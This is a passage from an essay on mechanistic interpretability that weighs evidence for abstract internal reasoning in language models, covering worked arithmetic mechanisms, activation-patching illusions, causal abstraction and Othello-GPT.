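where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, η is the step size, r is the maximum length of the final activation, and p is the highest probability the model gives either word on any training example. Once the model fits its training data well, p is close to zero. If λη is 0.001 and the last term is negligible, the distance shrinks by at least 0.1% per step, and after 5,000 steps less than 1% of it remains. In experiments with a more common training method, the vectors for unused words became nearly identical even without the penalty, as long as the model rescaled its final activation.

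The models used the same vectors to read words as to write them, so they represented "If dax then wug" almost the same way as "If dax then dax". Lazić and colleagues got the models to reason with new names by adding an attention head that copies words directly from the prompt to the output, training on a wide variety of names, and either freezing the word vectors or resetting them from time to time.

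A failure on new words therefore does not prove that a model lacks the rule. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes the more general point that errors can hide a competence the model has. But the repair required changing the architecture and training anew, so it doesn't show that the original models already had a general rule and just couldn't express it.

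The problem should be rare in everyday use, because language models split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces. But it does occur in large models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use, and Lazić and colleagues found that these tokens' vectors had collapsed in the same way.

Familiar words cause the opposite trouble, because what a model has learned about them can interfere with the form of an argument. Lazić and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which changing names or mentioning celebrities made language models worse on problems about logical fallacies. People have similar difficulties, as Yang and colleagues point out, citing research on reasoning that goes back to the 1960s. Most readers will see that this argument is invalid:

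- All daxes need water. Wugs need water. Therefore, wugs are daxes.

It is easier to accept "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers", which has the same form and a true conclusion.

A model that makes this mistake may have no general rule, or it may have one that competes with its knowledge of roses. Suppose the form of the invalid argument adds 4 points towards "invalid" and the true conclusion adds 5 towards "valid". The model would then give the wrong answer about roses but the right one about wugs, which it knows nothing about. To test this, a researcher could run the model on a valid argument about wugs, record the outputs of the heads that respond to form, and patch them into both invalid arguments. The judgement about wugs should change to "valid". The model already calls the argument about roses valid, but if both arguments depend on the same representation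 of form, the lead of "valid" over "invalid" should grow from 1 point to 9, because form would now add 4 points towards "valid" instead of "invalid".

### Addition as the hard case

Addition has an exact rule, but a correct answer is very weak evidence that a model follows it. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed the intermediate results 21 and then 42, but not how the model added 4 and 17. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that distinct internal states emerge when language models solve multi-digit arithmetic problems. This finding is also more about what a model represents between steps than how it carries them out.

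A network could add exactly by using angles. Consider the last digit of 6 + 9. If every digit is a point on a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or one full turn and 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. This is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. The network doesn't need to handle the angles themselves, because it can get the coordinates of the result from those of the two digits:

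cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 6 and 9, the cosine is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, and the sine is 0, which is the point for 5. To choose an answer, the network can score each digit by the cosine of its angle from this point. The digit 5 scores 1, but its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, so a small error could change the answer. A second circle, with the digits 108 degrees apart, adds 1 to the score for 5 and subtracts 0.31 from the scores for 4 and 6. The total for 5 is now 2, and no other digit scores above 0.5.

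This method is fully abstract because the same few multiplications work for every pair of digits. A model that had never seen 6 + 9 could still get it right if it had learned where 6 and 9 lie on the circle.

A set of narrow rules can produce the same answers. For 47 + 38, one rule might detect a number in the forties and a number in the thirties, and make answers from 70 to 88 more likely. A second rule might detect the final digits 7 and 8 and make answers that end in 5 more likely, which leaves 75 and 85. A third might detect that 7 and 8 add up to at least 10 and rule out answers below 80. Only 85 satisfies all three, although no single rule computes the sum.

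Both methods can be part of a process that combines a rough path with an exact one. If a model estimates that 47 + 38 is between 80 and 89, and separately finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 85, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include each final digit once. An estimate of 74 to 86 would be too wide, because it includes both 75 and 85. The rough path could use narrow rules about size, and the exact path could use angles or a table of digit pairs.

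A code for numbers that suits both paths would contain the number's size along one direction and its last digit on a circle:

(n, cos 36n°, sin 36n°)

As n increases, these points form a helix, rising steadily and completing one turn every ten numbers. Finding a helix in a model's activations would show that both kinds of information are available, but not that the model adds by rotating. Narrow rules could use the same helix, for example by responding to one stretch of it. The two findings would therefore be compatible, since the helix describes how the model stores numbers and the rules describe how it uses them. The only conflict is over whether a single operation handles all pairs of digits.

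Researchers could settle that by removing one component at a time. If the model uses a table, removing the component for 7 + 8 should damage sums that contain this pair and leave the others intact. If it uses angles, removing a component of the rotation should affect sums with many different digits. Researchers could also train a small model from scratch without 7 + 8 in its training data. A table would have no entry for that sum, but a rotation should still give 5.

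Using a lookup table does not rule out abstraction. Children memorize the sums of single digits and then use the same table in every column. They need 7 + 8 for the units column of 47 + 38 and for the tens column of 74 + 83. If removing a model's component for 7 + 8 made it get both sums wrong, the model would be using the same stored fact in both columns. If it got only the first sum wrong, it would have learned the fact separately for each column.

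<!-- Editor's note, not for print: The supplied pages did not include Todd et al. 2023, Nanda et al. 2023 (modular addition), Nikankin et al. 2024, Kantamneni and Tegmark 2025, the addition case in Lindsey et al. 2025, or any circuit study of syllogisms. Because named works must be checked in the original, their findings are left out: the arithmetic mechanisms stand as worked possibilities, not as results, and function vectors are described from Yang et al. and Wessel. The remit's contrast between those studies still needs their pages. -->

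## The argument from these findings to internal abstract reasoning

Someone who thinks that language models reason abstractly in their activations, without writing out the steps, can combine the findings into one argument:

1. A model's activations carry information structured like the domain.
2. The model uses this information.
3. The model produces some of its outputs through intermediate results.
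4. The model applies the same operations to different contents.
5. A process with these properties is abstract reasoning.

Therefore, some language models reason abstractly inside.

The conclusion follows only if the first four premises are true of the same process in the same model. Othello-GPT tracks a board and uses it, but seems to rely on many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Llama-3.1 can continue a pattern such as "dax wug dax" with new words, but the task gives the model hardly any domain to represent. Good evidence for one premise in Othello-GPT and for another in Llama does not show that both are true of either model.

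### Information structured like the domain

The best evidence for this premise is that linear probes can read almost every square of the Othello board from the model's activations. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell writes that she was impressed by the linear probes but not by the original nonlinear ones, which might have computed the board state themselves. She became more impressed after she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

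Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection from an anonymous reviewer. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, but a classifier with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in its output. That wouldn't lead anyone to say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the reviewer questions why we should say that Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a simple linear readout recovers the board's state, even though the network could have scattered it in a tangled form. They also plotted the probe directions for all the squares in two dimensions. Neighbouring squares lay near each other, and the rows and columns formed rough lines.

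The plot is less convincing evidence than the linear readout. Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of the grid with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so some of the pattern may come from the probing method. Also, nobody has shown that the model uses the layout.

A sceptic can easily accept this premise, since even tables of word counts contain enough information to reconstruct rough maps and calendars. The dispute therefore depends much more on whether models use such information.

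### Edits that switch on a dormant path

When researchers edit the Othello model's internal board, its predicted moves change to match, and when they move the taxi model's internal position, its next turn changes. Researchers usually infer from such results that the model was already using whatever they edited. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this inference can fail when researchers patch only one direction of an activation.

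Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so nothing reads the first unit. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies values from a run where the input was 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
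| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| only the sum of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch sets the sum of the first two units to 5 and leaves their difference at 1. The output changes to 5 because the patch activates the second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run. It does so using a difference between the two runs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output. A researcher could therefore mistake the result for evidence of where the network stores the input.

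Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained two directions meant to encode whether the recipient's name comes first or second, one in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little and the other in the residual stream. The figures below are the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

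| What the researchers copied | MLP layer (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| the whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part is whatever has no effect on the layer's output in the case of the MLP layer, and whatever the name-mover heads do not read in the case of the residual stream. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when this part is removed. Copying the MLP layer's whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

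MLP layers are prone to this problem because at least 2,304 of this layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream instead. Earlier layers add all their output at a position to the stream there, so none of it can bypass a patch at that position.

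The problem also affects knowledge editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along one direction are closely related to edits made with ROME, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared on two-hop questions. A successful ROME edit therefore does not show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these directions are facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and a good method should be able to find them.

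Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the one that really carries the input. But even that unit's direction is partly disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that without the disconnected part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

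Wu and colleagues' calculation uses a direction shorter than length 1. If we scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the loss larger. Their broader point still holds, because the illusory direction, treated the same way, also gives 5, so the test cannot separate the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this small example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions.

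Wu and colleagues also question whether the GPT-2 result needs explaining. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as roughly a 50% reduction in preference, even though the model would still choose the same name. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably shifts the preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

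Another criticism is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in the factual recall experiments on a single pair of facts, so the direction may represent no more than "give this answer". This criticism doesn't apply to their experiments with names, where they tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

Both teams obtained similar results in GPT-2, about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% to 75% in the residual stream. It is still unclear whether the MLP layer contains two signals about name order that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because an effective direction exists even with random weights and because nearly exact cancellation would have to be common.

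### How large should an effect be?

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a patch that copies the whole activation at the same place. This patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves a score by 4 points and one direction moves it by 6, the rest must move it by −2, so the direction's larger effect does not mean that it isolates the concept better.

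In one test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, researchers compared the model's scores for "terrible" and "great" after a movie review. A direction trained in the usual way moved the difference between the scores about three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the new review instead of rewarding larger effects. Even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. That direction may still be in the right place, but the size of its effect is not extra evidence that it is.

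These problems are less likely to affect the main results on board games and taxi routes. The "mine" directions came from probes trained to read the board, and the junction directions came from averages of activations, so neither were trained to change the output. The edits were also made in the residual stream. Results from steering at far above normal strength are more doubtful, as with the function vector that Wessel added at 25 times its usual size. An edit that large can show that a path exists without showing that the model normally uses it.

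### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's activations, swap that part between two runs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If they allow any nonlinear mapping between variables and activations, almost any algorithm with the right outputs can pass.

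Consider a network that says "yes" when two switches are in different positions. At a middle layer, the four possible inputs produce four different activations, P, Q, R and S. One hypothesis is that the network compares the switches after this layer, so the layer still holds each switch separately. Another is that it has already compared them. A researcher could label the activations to suit either hypothesis:

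| Switches | Activation | Labels if it compares later | Labels if it has already compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | P | first off, second off | same, second off |
| off, on | Q | first off, second on | different, second on |
| on, off | R | first on, second off | different, second off |
| on, on | S | first on, second on | same, second on |

To test the hypothesis that the comparison has already happened, the researcher takes P and changes "same" to "different". This gives the labels of R, "different, second off", so the researcher inserts R, and the network outputs "yes", as predicted. Every other swap also works, but every swap works for the rival hypothesis too. Because the labels contain the comparison, the test would succeed even if the layer had only copied the two switches.

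The same trick works on larger networks, as long as different inputs produce different activations and the researcher may relabel those activations freely. The problem is the same as with a probe that computes the answer itself, and intervening does not solve it, because the mapping determines which activation to insert.

Allowing only linear mappings makes the test somewhat more convincing. If the layer just stores the two switch positions as two numbers, no straight line separates "same" from "different", so a linear mapping can't produce the second set of labels. But it would also miss variables that a network stores along curves. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues (2025) noticed that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that such a mapping may also "learn the task".

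Little of the evidence that the model represents the Othello board depends on a flexible mapping. Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes for their first edits, but Nanda and colleagues got about the same results by adding a single direction to the model's activations.

### Intermediate results and the choice of examples

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Comparable swaps in Sonnet 4.5 worked on 70% of 50 prompts. These experiments are the best evidence that some answers depend on intermediate results.

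Lindsey and colleagues, however, published successes chosen from a larger number of attempts, and selection can make weak evidence look strong. If an edit merely made a model name one of the 50 state capitals at random, a researcher who tried 20 prompts would still have about a one in three chance of getting the expected capital at least once. But random answers could not plausibly match the expected ones on 70% of 50 prompts. Selection therefore casts little doubt on the claim that *some* outputs depend on intermediate results, but much more on any claim about how often they do.

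The premise can hold even if the model also has a shortcut, because it requires only that the intermediate result contribute to the answer. If "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" directly, the model might not need the Texas step, but that step can still contribute. Similarly, someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 may also work it out, and either method could be enough to get the answer. The Texas step seems to contribute in Llama, where suppressing the Texas neurons changed the answer.

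### The same operations on different contents

The clearest example of a general operation comes from a very small network. Beckmann and Queloz describe 2023 work in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 gives 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got nearly all its training sums right but did poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

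The researchers found that the model had learned to add angles, as in the example of 6 + 9, using circles of five frequencies. At various points in training, they removed the components for this method to see how well memorisation worked alone, then removed everything else to see how well the method worked alone. The method had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped, which happened as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

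This network seems to satisfy the first four premises. It represents numbers on circles, uses those representations, computes the coordinates of the sum on the way to an answer, and applies the same multiplications to every pair of numbers. But it only does modular addition, and most people would hesitate to call it a language model.

There are reasons to doubt that the small model's result carries over to large models. The small model switched to the general method only when training penalised large weights, and a large model has room for many more special rules. Mitchell suspects that current language models rely on such rules "at a much larger scale" than Othello-GPT does. But ordinary text is extremely varied, and Li and Webb's small models learned a general rule more readily when they had more words to apply it to. Beckmann and Queloz also cite research suggesting that large models use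 several frequencies for ordinary addition. This is evidence that large models handle numbers in a similar way to the small model, but it doesn't show that they use one operation for every pair.

The best evidence in large models is the set of attention heads whose rule for completing patterns works even with unfamiliar words. But part of the signal is tied to particular words, and function vectors can depend on the format of the question. The argument's premise is therefore best supported for narrow operations such as choosing which word to repeat.

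Mitchell argues that if Othello-GPT had an abstract model of the game, it should adapt easily to a 10 × 10 board. The current model can't be tested this way because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would add the tokens, train the model on a few games on the larger board, and compare it with a model that starts untrained. Othello-GPT should need far fewer games if it had learned in general how discs trap each other, but its advantage should be smaller on the new squares if it had learned separate rules for each part of the old board.

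### Would that be reasoning?

A pocket calculator stores digits, uses them, carries intermediate results from one column to the next, and treats every column the same way. It satisfies the first four premises, but few people would say that it reasons. So either reasoning is much more common than we thought, or the definition in the fifth premise is incomplete.

Induction heads in language models repeat sequences from earlier in the text, and they do this just as well for random tokens as for "Harry Potter". Beckmann and Queloz accept that this is a general procedure that doesn't depend on content, but they don't count it as understanding a principle because it doesn't connect any facts.

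Their own account is about understanding, which they see as grasping connections and divide into three levels. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it makes factual connections between things and can track changes. At the highest, it finds a principle that unifies many facts. They place the modular addition network at the highest level because it replaced a list of sums with one rule that also covers new sums. One can accept this account and still reject the fifth premise, since they explicitly distinguish understanding from abstract reasoning that applies across domains.

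They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, such as how to add angles, which training has fixed in the weights, from "fluid" understanding, which would let a model find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They say the main test of fluid understanding is the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Models now do very well on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model. But models usually write out long reasoning before they answer such puzzles, so a high score does not show what their activations could do without it.

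Millière and Buckner are wary of using test scores to decide whether language models reason. They point out that terms such as "reasoning" usually refer implicitly to human psychology, and that tests for people rely on assumptions about how people reach their answers. They give an example from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard false-belief puzzles, but another study found that small changes to the puzzles made language models do much worse. Millière and Buckner are equally critical of dismissing a model because it only predicts the next token, since this restates what the model does without explaining how. They think interventions are the right way to find out how, but that it takes further argument to show that the mechanisms found amount to reasoning.

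Mitchell wants a world model to be causal, relevant to the task, abstract, and easy to use for answering questions. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal and relevant, but doesn't think anyone has shown it to be abstract or easy to use. She compares the model's many local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of planets by placing circles on circles. She contrasts these with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes it easy to answer various questions.

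Beckmann and Queloz think language models differ from people in using very different mechanisms in parallel. But Mitchell thinks people probably mix abstract models with rules of thumb too, though they cannot learn nearly as many specific rules as language models can. She guesses that our limited memory, speed and energy force us to form more general models.

Other sceptics would not say that a system reasons if it is unreliable on new cases. The taxi model is a difficult case for them because researchers could decode its position with 99% accuracy in the rides used to reconstruct its map, yet 8.5% of those rides left the real streets. One could say that the model had the competence but sometimes failed to use it, as people do when they are tired. Millière and Buckner note that this explanation needs independent evidence, because otherwise it could be used to defend any theory against any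 failure.

Beckmann and colleagues supply some of that evidence. In 24% of the illegal moves, the model still represented the true junction most strongly, but weaker signals from wrong junctions were enough to cause the error. Removing those signals cut the probability of an illegal move by 90%, which makes it hard to attribute the errors to a faulty map. A sceptic can still reply that knowing where you are is part of navigating, and that the model's ability is limited if it breaks down on long rides.

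### Which disagreements are factual

A disagreement is about facts if the two sides expect different results from some experiment. By this standard, several of the disputes are factual:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| How often does a model answer two-hop questions through the bridge entity? | Swap the bridge entity in a random sample of questions |
| Does Othello-GPT have a general rule as well as local ones? | Remove the neurons for one row and test moves there and elsewhere |
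| Does the MLP layer in GPT-2 contain two signals that cancel? | Look for both in ordinary runs and remove each one separately |

Other disputes could continue even after researchers had made every relevant measurement. Two people might agree completely on how the modular addition network works and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning or arithmetic. The same is true of whether a large set of mostly correct local rules counts as a "world model", and of much of the argument over the word "illusion".

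The choice of words still matters, because anyone who hears that a model reasons will probably expect it to cope with unfamiliar problems, which none of the first four premises guarantees. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking about separate abilities instead of whether a model has a world model. In one of their training runs, the model learned which moves were legal and which direction its destination was in before it could locate itself precisely. Halfway through that run, there was a clear answer about each ability, but no useful answer about whether the model had a world model.

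### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion is that some language models contain mechanisms of this kind. It requires the first four premises to all hold for at least one process. One well-tested example is therefore enough, even if researchers selected it and the model uses shortcuts elsewhere. The fifth premise is needed only to call the mechanism reasoning.

A stronger conclusion is that such mechanisms are common. To support it, the claims about use, intermediate results and general operations must hold across a sample that wasn't selected for successful cases. Failed attempts to trace a mechanism also make it hard to estimate how common these mechanisms are. If researchers can trace the model's computation in only 250 of 1,000 ordinary prompts, and find a suitable mechanism in 200 of those, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, because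 the other 750 prompts might all lack the mechanism or all have it.

The strongest possible conclusion is that such mechanisms explain most of what models do. This requires quantifying the premises about use and intermediate results, because a mechanism could be active in nearly every answer but contribute little to each. Researchers would have to remove the mechanism and measure how much performance drops across a wide range of tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the main J-space directions from Claude, it failed almost every two-hop question but judged sentiment nearly as well as before. A mechanism can therefore be essential for one kind of task and explain little of a model's behaviour on others.
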